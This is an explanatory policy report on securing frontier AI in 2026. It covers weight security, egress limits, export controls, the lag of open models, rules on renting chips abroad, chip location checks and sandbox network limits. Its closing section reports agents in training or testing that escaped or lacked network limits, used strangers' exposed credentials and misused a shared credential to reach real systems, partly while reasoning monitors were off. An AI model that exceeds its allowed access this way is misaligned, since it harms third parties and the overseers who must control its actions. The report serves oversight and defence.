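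Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory agrees to specify which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. It also agrees to keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, limit who can reach them and have outsiders test its defences. It may use other measures if they achieve the same result.

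The code doesn't set a RAND level, so two companies can sign it and aim for quite different degrees of protection. Its security duties for a model end when the developer publishes the weights. They also don't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

### Slowing the way out

A thief who has got past the logins still has to move a very large file. Egress controls take advantage of this by limiting how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights. The time the thief needs is

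t = N × b / r

where N is the number of weights, b the number of bytes that each takes up, and r the rate at which data can leave.

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte. Copying the model out over a connection of 10 gigabits a second (1.25 gigabytes a second) would take 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At one megabyte a second, it would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

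The limit also slows the answers customers pay for. If a token takes up four bytes and each user receives 50 tokens a second, each user's answers use 200 bytes a second.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Users the system could answer at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | About 6 million |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 5,000 |
| 32 kilobytes a second | About a year | 160 |

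These figures help explain why RAND's experts had a heated debate about such limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that hardly affects legitimate use, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Both views have some basis, since a research cluster with few users could operate under the lowest limit in the table but a popular chatbot couldn't. A developer can reduce the conflict between security and use by sending customers' answers through a text-only interface and holding all other traffic to a much lower rate. It also has to count the outgoing data from every site that stores a copy of the weights, because a low limit at one data centre achieves little if another has a fast connection.

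In 2025, Anthropic called its own limits on how fast data can leave its network "preliminary" and didn't publish the rate. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that an intruder who had compromised much of its systems would still find it very hard to take the weights undetected. When it announced the measures, Anthropic said the work had already forced it to learn how data leave its network, which made intrusions easier to detect. The company thought it might one day have to move its weights to a network with no outside connection.

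A slow connection only delays the theft of model weights, so somebody has to notice the theft before it finishes. RAND warns that most intrusions by the most advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. If nobody is watching the traffic, a transfer that takes 11.6 days is no better than one that takes 13 minutes. Much of the protection comes from detecting unusual traffic, which works better when normal traffic is low and predictable.

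An egress limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building. It covers a copy at a cloud partner only if the partner applies the same limit. Anthropic says it requires equivalent security from third parties that host its models. The limit also doesn't stop someone from using the model where it is with a stolen login, or from collecting its answers for distillation, because those answers leave as ordinary traffic.

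Keeping weights in one place also does little to protect the knowledge of how to build such a model, because a developer can't confine what its researchers know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's security levels to this knowledge, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. According to the report, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that learned a year's worth of such improvements could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computation. It would still need the chips and the data, so stolen weights would be more immediately useful.

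### Weights as a controlled export

Security measures are meant to stop thieves from taking model weights. Export law also applies to the developer, which may have good reasons to keep copies abroad, such as giving foreign customers faster service.

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) placed export controls (ECCN 4E091) on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The bureau reasoned that if weights were diverted even once, a terrorist group could gain permanent access to the model's full abilities, and further copying would be hard to stop.

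A company needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, and the bureau would refuse one by default for most destinations. It exempted companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. If they met security conditions, these companies could store weights almost anywhere, but not in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. An American company could have kept a copy in its own data centre in Brazil without a licence, but it would have needed one to give a copy to a Brazilian company.

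The 2025 rule put no new limits on using a model through an application or an API. It also exempted employees of American and partner-country companies from its deemed-export requirement, so a French engineer at Anthropic could have worked with the weights. Lutnick's June 2026 order restricted both foreign users and foreign staff. The 2025 rule was therefore much closer than the order to what export law clearly allows and to what a developer can enforce.

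The bureau exempted all open weights. It knew of no open model above the threshold and judged that, for the moment, the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. A developer could also retrain an open model without making it subject to the control, as long as the extra training stayed below 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the model's total, whichever was higher.

Another exemption was for closed models that were no more capable than the best open one. The bureau reasoned that nobody would divert a closed model when a better one was freely available. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, and the control would have applied to a closed model only while it was more capable than the best open one.

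Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind the rule, according to Pillsbury. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told its enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But the rule's text stayed in the regulations, so companies had to judge how risky it was to ignore it.

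The bureau sent a final rule rescinding parts of the framework for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, the government still had a control on weights in its regulations that it had promised not to use. That control, ECCN 4E091, formally ended on 19 November 2026, when a new rule mostly about chips and rented computing power removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule abolished the extension of the control to foreign models trained on American chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

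No standing rule now requires a licence for model weights just because the model is powerful. Commerce's general restrictions on embargoed countries, listed organisations and military uses probably still apply to unpublished weights, as they do to other technology. Commerce can also send another private letter like the one in June, but a company planning a foreign data centre can't look up in advance what such a letter would require.

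Removing the control probably had little immediate effect, because nobody had enforced it and developers have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights. The greater loss is the security conditions for copies abroad. A developer can decide how well to protect a copy in a new country, and export law generally doesn't require it to show the US government its plans first.

### How long before an open model catches up

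All these measures protect weights that a developer wants to keep private. If another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, anyone can get the same abilities without stealing anything, and no rule about where weights are kept can recall the copies.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by several months, according to recent estimates. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the gap between the best models of each kind was four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, a model it dated to about six months earlier.

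Part of the difference comes from how people count. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 only a little over four months later, in mid-June. The choice of test also matters, since a developer can match a rival's general ability and still be well behind in hacking.

The head start that a restriction gives to defenders is roughly

H = L − D

where L is the lag, counted from the day the closed model is ready, and D is the delay before defenders can use it. If L is four months and defenders get the model at once, they have four months. If the government first takes 30 days to review it, they have about three, because developers of open models don't stop work during the review. With a lag of seven months, the same review would leave six.

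Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners on 7 April 2026. If open models lag closed ones by four months, a comparable open model would have been due by early August, or by early November if the lag is seven months. But in July, Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models at attacking a simulated network and exploiting browser flaws, which suggests that four months was too short an estimate for the most dangerous skills.

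Open models may also take longer to match a restricted model than one on general sale. Most estimates of the lag compare open models with closed ones that anyone can buy, and some developers have trained their models on the closed models' answers, a practice called distillation. They can't easily do this with a model they can't access, and Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models. If copying matters as much as American officials claim, withholding a model slows its imitators. Others believe copying is only a minor factor, in which case the published estimates should hold fairly well for restricted models too.

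The same lag limits what a thief gains from stealing a model's weights, and so how long that model needs the strictest security. A developer that kept the weights safe for a year would probably have protected them for as long as they were worth stealing, though by then it would have newer weights to protect.

A head start of a few months helps only if defenders fix vulnerabilities in that time, and the early Glasswing partners were slow to patch what they found. A four-month lead would help a browser maker that can send a fix to all its users within days, but a hospital or water company that updates its systems once a year would get almost nothing from it.

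### The case for limiting open release

The strongest reason to limit open release is that nobody can undo it, so testers need to find any dangerous ability beforehand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

Ignoring open models also undermines limits on closed ones, because companies that obey those limits lose customers to companies that don't have to.

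A limit could delay publication instead of banning it permanently. Developers could submit open models for testing before publishing them, or wait until defenders had used a comparable closed model for some time. If every leading open developer waited three months longer, the head start in the formula would grow by about three months. It would hardly change if only American developers waited, because Chinese companies publish the leading open models.

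### The case against

The bureau's reasons for exempting open weights in 2025 are still good. Open weights let small research groups study safety, governments test models independently and small companies build products that large developers neglect. The bureau's example was translation software. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open models also improve security. Outsiders can inspect them and build defences with them, though this helps little when an attacker has the same model and the defender is slow.

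Open weights also protect users from the kind of shutdown Anthropic's customers went through in June. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that it would hurt the American companies too if the United States could switch models off overnight, National Law Review reported.

Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* says that restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI increased interest in open models. As evidence, it cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, where the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. But Commerce didn't issue its order until 12 June, so most of that fall must have had other causes, probably including price. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than most AI customers can, so they aren't typical of the market.

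A ban would be hard to enforce and might be unconstitutional. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A file that thousands of people have already copied is not such a chokepoint. Meyers (2026) asks in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could put a ban into practice. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under American law, but that any licensing system should include protections for free speech in case they do.

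There are commercial interests on both sides of the debate. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter against regulating open weights. Many of its signatories sell access to open models or want to reduce the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The same article cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which undercut their prices. These interests don't prove either side wrong, but they are a reason to give the test results more weight than the letters.

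A blanket ban on publishing model weights looks hard to justify while open models remain well behind in the most dangerous skills. The case for testing each leading open model before publication is much stronger, because publication is permanent and delaying a harmless model for the weeks a test takes would do little harm.

### Policy in Washington and Beijing

The American government has chosen neither a ban nor compulsory tests, and in August it left open-weight models out of its voluntary review. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that month that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours" after it was finished. His objection applies more to detailed technical rules than to a simple duty to let the government test a model first.

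In July the White House reportedly favoured bans on particular Chinese models over a general ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the White House had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a looser mix of technical defences against copying, limits on what public bodies may buy, and support for American open models. The purchasing limits can keep a Chinese model out of government offices, but they don't stop criminals from downloading it.

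China let its companies keep publishing model weights through the summer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that permits almost any use, and Moonshot promised to publish the full weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July. Publication has helped Chinese companies win users abroad, where many customers can't or won't depend on an American provider. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than a billion times, according to National Law Review.

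Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects this to change. He told Dawn that if people consider models at the level of Mythos risky, "China will also not want them to be open". An open model that can break into American networks can also break into Chinese ones, so Beijing has its own security reason to stop such a release, though it would lose some of the foreign influence that open models bring. If Beijing did stop such releases, the lag would probably grow quickly, and American restrictions on closed models would delay wider access to these capabilities for longer than they do now.

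## Control of rented computing power and of where chips are

People need computing power to use a model's weights, whether they stole them or downloaded them freely. Weights are easy to copy, so governments that can't track them have tried to control the hardware instead. AI servers are heavy, expensive and marked with serial numbers, and a large cluster needs a building and a power supply that are hard to hide. A handful of American companies design most of the best chips. The same chips can both train and run models, so limiting them can slow the development of new models and the use of copied ones.

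The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Until November 2026 it mostly controlled where chips could go and who could own them, and paid much less attention to who used them over a network.

### How renting became a gap

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent time on one in Malaysia. It sends in data and gets results back, while the chip stays in Malaysia. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that this service wasn't subject to its rules. BIS reasoned that the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

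In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't expressly say whether renting them to such an entity counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast on the Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years. Meta had about that much worldwide at the start of 2024. Some of the new capacity served American companies, but Patel thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

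BIS first issued a warning. When it stopped enforcing the Biden rule in May 2025, it told suppliers to treat training models for Chinese companies on rented chips as a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A red flag requires a supplier to ask more questions but is not a ban.

Dropping the Biden rule also created doubt about the rules for chips sold outright to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. On 31 May 2026 Commerce said it would enforce licence requirements for those sales. One industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had been shipped by then, according to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. Quartz (2026) reported a BIS spokesperson as saying that the guidance only clarified requirements "in place since 2023".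 FDD (2026), a policy institute that favours tougher controls, complained that the administration's measures conflicted, because it had blocked Chinese subsidiaries from buying key components while authorising sales of some higher-end chips to China itself in return for a share of the revenue.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS released an interim final rule on remote access on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The "interim final" form let BIS put the rule into effect before taking comments, which were due by 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reads this odd wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

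Under the new section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of computing power. The export rules measure a chip's power in units of total processing performance (TPP). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran.

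Section 744.24, like Anthropic's own sales rule, depends on ownership rather than citizenship, so a Stockholm company with a parent in Shenzhen counts towards the limit. A customer from any country also counts if it trains models for a restricted company or provides models to it, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The supplier therefore has to find out about its customer's customers. BIS expects it to get evidence that the data centre has checked who directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This partly solves a problem that model developers have with resellers, who lose sales by turning people away. A data centre that neglects its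 checks may now be unable to buy more chips.

The duty continues after delivery. A data centre that bought its chips for European customers and later rents them to Chinese ones needs a licence once it passes the threshold, even if someone else imported the chips. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, although the chips stay where they are. Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that it is unclear what happens to a centre that applies in time but has no answer by then.

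The rule also adds five countries to the roughly 40 that already needed licences for advanced chips, and reaffirms an older test based on a data centre's main user.

| Control | Where it applies | When a licence is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Older end-use test (§ 744.23) | Worldwide | A restricted company buys the chips, or uses more than half of a data centre's computing power |
| New remote-access test (§ 744.24) | Worldwide, outside the United States | Restricted companies get more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or a linked group |
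| Added country licences (§ 742.6) | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Advanced chips go to or move within the country, whoever uses them |

American companies' data centres in the five countries don't need the country licence if their suppliers report each month what they shipped and to whom. But the remote-access test still applies to these companies. An American cloud provider in Malaysia can receive its chips without a licence but still need one before renting a thousand of them to a Chinese firm.

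The remote-access test has an exception for systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as a shop's recommendation system. Suppliers must report these arrangements to BIS. Katten advises clients to check before relying on the exception, because BIS's introduction to the rule seems to require a licence for the same systems after 90 days.

### How many chips make 12 million TPP

A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

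989.5 × 16 = 15,832

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold when it rents 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, to restricted companies. National Law Review estimates that fewer chips are needed if they are newer.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
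| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Four of Nvidia's GB300 racks, each holding 72 B300s, are enough.

BIS adds up all the restricted companies' use at a site. It also combines data centres that share work "as a unified whole", including over a digital link. Two sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese customers provide 6.3 million TPP each, which is under the limit. If the operator runs them as one system, the combined 12.7 million TPP requires a licence.

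The older majority test and the new threshold cover different cases. A data centre that rents 800 of its 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company passes the majority test, because that is only 8% of its capacity, but it exceeds the new threshold. A small centre that rents 400 of its 600 H100s to the same company fails the majority test but is well under the new threshold.

WilmerHale calls 12 million notably low. Under the Biden rule, a supplier could send a customer up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. Whether 12 million is low in practice depends on what the customer wants to use the computing power for.

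### Enough to run a leading model, but not to train one

At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose a training run achieves 40% of that, or 3 × 10¹⁷. Training a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would then take

10²⁵ / (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 33 million seconds

or a little over a year. A model at the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ would take more than ten years. Working with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve both times, because a chip can do twice as many operations a second at the same TPP. A developer trying to keep up with the leading laboratories still couldn't wait that long.

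Running a finished model takes far less computing power. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory to hold them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 13 chips are enough, and two servers of eight chips each leave some spare memory for the computation. The threshold would allow about 47 copies on this setup. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, or 2 × 10¹² operations. If the chips reach only 10% of their top speed, a cautious guess for this kind of work, together they produce about 37,500 tokens a second, enough to give 750 users 50 tokens a second each. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token and could serve several times as many users.

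A national chatbot would need much more than that, but an intelligence agency or a criminal group running a few hundred hacking agents would not. The chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly, whereas copies of a finished model can work independently in unconnected data centres. The threshold doesn't cap the total a company rents worldwide, so it restricts training more tightly than use.

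This fits the rule's stated purpose, which is to make it harder for restricted companies to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI. The rule would do much less against someone who already had a stolen copy of a restricted model or an open-weight model of similar ability. It also leaves plenty of computing power for retraining an open model, including to remove its safeguards.

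### Objections to the rule

Nvidia lobbied against the rule and argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The argument has some merit if customers respond by buying Chinese chips. But data centres without large Chinese customers can still buy American chips, so the lost sales should come mostly from the business that the rule is meant to stop. The cost of the checks falls on more data centres, because even one that has never had a Chinese customer must be able to prove it.

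Delayed licences also worry lenders, because a new data centre may depend on one large tenant to repay its debts, and a delay can leave the building finished but the chips idle. The law firm Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) advises lenders to check which customers and licences a project relies on before releasing funds.

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear authority for all parts of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power, but the bill has not become law. The rule still looks easier to defend than the June order on Anthropic's models, because the chips left the United States and export law has long attached conditions to how buyers use exported goods. BIS's argument that a change of tenants is a "transfer" is weaker.

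BIS's account of the past is weaker still. It now says that its 2023 rule already covered data centres used mainly by restricted companies. National Law Review ridicules the idea that the rule had covered them all along, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. BIS can argue that chips bought chiefly to serve one Chinese tenant were always "for" that tenant. But it had twice told the industry that selling computing capacity wasn't an export. BIS encourages violators to report themselves, so an operator that believed those statements now has to decide whether to do so.

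Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity in foreign data centres before a rule arrived, according to The Tech Portal. They can still rent chips inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported. BIS can inspect an American data centre more easily than a Malaysian one, but the tenant gets the same computing power from either.

Chinese companies may also be able to buy chips. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed licence applications to sell China chips below 21,000 TPP that meet certain conditions case by case, instead of presumptively refusing them (BIS 2026). These chips include Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as an H100. If BIS approves many such sales, Chinese companies will have less need to rent these chips abroad, and a strict rule on renting will achieve less.

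Singapore's government said it was studying the details and discussing trusted access for its companies with American officials, according to Mediafax's *SUA iau măsuri pentru a bloca accesul de la distanță al Chinei*. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) noted that, the week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister had said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Cooperation may help countries get licences, since BIS says it will consider each country's export controls when it decides on them. BIS has also threatened measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

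### Chips that went astray

A limit on renting matters less to a company that has its own smuggled chips. American prosecutors have accused China-linked smuggling rings of trying to move more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors into China, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On 1 October the authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth over $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

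The most prominent investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect that Megaspeed also diverted chips to China, but the company denies this. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

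Reports about the company give very different sums, which measure different things. The Tech Portal puts the company's purchases from Nvidia at more than $4.8 billion over two years. El Español cites a Reuters figure of at least $7.5 billion for shipments that the former executive allegedly arranged to Chinese companies, and Johnson mentions $12 billion in deals. None of these figures is an established total for chips that entered China.

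There are only rough estimates of total chip smuggling. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that about 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024. They would have made up about 10% of the country's capacity for training AI and 6% of its capacity for running it, or as much as 40% and 30% on the highest estimates. If all were H100s, they would amount to about 185 times the new rental threshold. Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That could be true of the detected cases even if total smuggling is significant, because undetected smuggling isn't counted.

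Enforcement depends heavily on tips and paperwork. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected because of their information. The US government has also reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments. A tracker in a crate can reveal a diverted delivery, but only until someone unpacks the servers.

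### Locating a chip by signal delay

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described it as still impossible to know where a chip was, or who owned it, after export, and listed the problem as one for researchers to solve. The leading proposal for locating chips uses the time a signal takes to travel.

A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it, which proves that this particular chip is answering, and returns it. The server times the round trip. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond, so

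d ≤ 200 × t / 2

where d is the chip's distance in kilometres and t is the round trip in milliseconds. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China. If it is in Hanoi, less than 200 km from the Chinese border, the same answer rules out very little.

The calculation gives only a maximum distance. Internet cables rarely run straight, and traffic and processing add time, so a chip 100 km away might also take 10 milliseconds to answer. An owner can delay an answer but can't send it faster than light. Light travels about 50% faster through air than through glass, so a very cautious inspector who couldn't rule out a radio link would allow 1,500 km. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes timing the signal from several servers, which narrows the chip's position to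 the area where the circles around them overlap and helps most near a border.

The method can't track a chip continuously. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that a chip can't respond during shipping and storage because it has no power or connection. A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled or may be awaiting repair, so someone has to check in person. The method also fails if someone copies the chip's key to another machine.

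Passing a location check shows where a chip is, but not who is using it. A chip in Malaysia would pass every time even if a company in Shenzhen used it remotely all day. Location checks can expose smuggling, but only the new customer checks address renting.

### Chip makers' tools and the Chip Security Act

Some chip-tracking technology already exists. Google reportedly tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. In December 2025 Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips. It estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, and Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that it could tell which country a chip was in. TRT World reported that Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell chips first and that customers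 could choose whether to install the software. It is therefore useful to honest owners, but smugglers would not install it.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The Commerce Department could choose among several mechanisms, including inspections, company declarations and signal-delay checks, and would have up to a year after enactment to require one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" inspections, which a dishonest owner could prepare for, and that a year is too long. Both objections are fair, although Commerce could inspect without notice or act sooner.

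The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't confirm his account. Country-level checks are very likely feasible, given Google's reported practice and Nvidia's own product, but it is less certain that they would work reliably against owners who try to defeat them.

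*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says manufacturers could add delay checks to advanced chips through a firmware update. If they had to build new chips instead, replacing a large share of those in use would take more than a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Chips that have already been smuggled are the hardest case, because someone has to find them before updating them.

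China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a way into secure systems, and Nvidia denies that they could. Security specialists told TRT World that chips' locations can be checked without exposing customers' data. The bill provides only for locating chips, not for switching them off.

The bill's prospects have improved since the Megaspeed affair. It is one of three chip-security bills that senators have considered adding to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate banking committee, signalled support for the first time for a set of bills on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

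Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before operating. This could make smuggled chips unusable, not just detectable. It would also give foreign buyers more reason to fear American chips, since they saw in June how quickly the US government could cut off a model.

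## Limits on what a model may reach on a network

A model that runs on legally exported chips, with closely guarded weights and a vetted user, can still damage a stranger's computer if it has network access to that computer. This happened repeatedly in 2026, mostly while developers were training or testing their models. Network limits should have kept those models away from other people's systems, but some failed and others were never switched on.

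### Grades of network access

An agent can run programs and edit files inside its sandbox. Whoever sets up the sandbox decides what the agent can contact outside it.

| Grade | What the agent can reach | Typical use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet | Files in the sandbox | Tests of hacking ability | Some tasks become impossible |
| Stored copy of the web | Pages saved in advance | Training a model to do research | The copy goes out of date and has gaps |
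| Approved addresses | Listed sites and services | Installing software, using a company's own databases | A listed service may have wider connections |
| Open internet with logging | Almost anything | Live research, booking, buying | A log records damage but doesn't prevent it |

Even the strictest grade usually needs one network link, because the model runs on other machines and sends its commands to the sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to permit only this link when they measure hacking ability, and to check the setting before every test. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic first works out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes beyond its task.

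According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, before July 2026 some of its research tasks had no internet access, while others could use a limited browser or install software. OpenAI has since restricted high-risk work to a service that supplies stored web pages. Other research can fetch live pages only with case-by-case approval.

A short list of approved addresses may allow more access than it seems to. Suppose an agent can contact only its company's mail server. Through it, the agent can send a message to anyone with an email address. To know what an agent can reach, its operator has to trace every service that the approved services connect to, and then the connections of those services.

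### Credentials and who controls them

Network rules determine which machines an agent can contact, and its credentials, such as passwords and access keys, determine what it may do there. An agent that helps an accountant may need to connect to the company's bank. With a read-only key, it can list payments but not make them.

Anthropic tells testers to keep access keys outside the sandbox, so that an agent can't copy them and use them elsewhere. Before July, many of OpenAI's research tasks shared a single credential for an internal service. OpenAI removed it from new tasks after agents misused it. Separate credentials for each task would have made it easier to see which agent had done what.

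A developer can limit only the credentials it issues. During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents found working credentials that strangers had left exposed on the internet. The agents also used four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI (2026). Once an agent has an open connection, its developer can't easily stop it from using a stranger's password, so the developer needs to limit network access even if it manages its own keys perfectly.

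During training, the developer usually sets both limits. During testing, an outside company may run the sandbox, and the developer then depends on that company's settings. When a customer uses an agent, the business deploying it chooses its tools and accounts. An employee can then widen the agent's reach by connecting another account.

Models need the strictest limits during research, because they may not have finished their safety training and testers often remove safeguards to see what a model can do. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* makes this distinction between research and customer use. Until the summer of 2026, though, OpenAI's protection was in some ways weaker in research. The monitors that read its models' reasoning didn't run on the hacking tests that led to the July break-in.

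### The incidents of 2026

In the table, "missing" means the developer or tester had never put the intended limit in place, and "passed" means the agent got around an existing limit. The time to disclosure starts at the first known act in the incident.

| Date | Developer | Limit | Effect on others | Time to disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | Missing: offline tests had internet access | Unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents | About three months | Paused outside hacking tests and riskier training |
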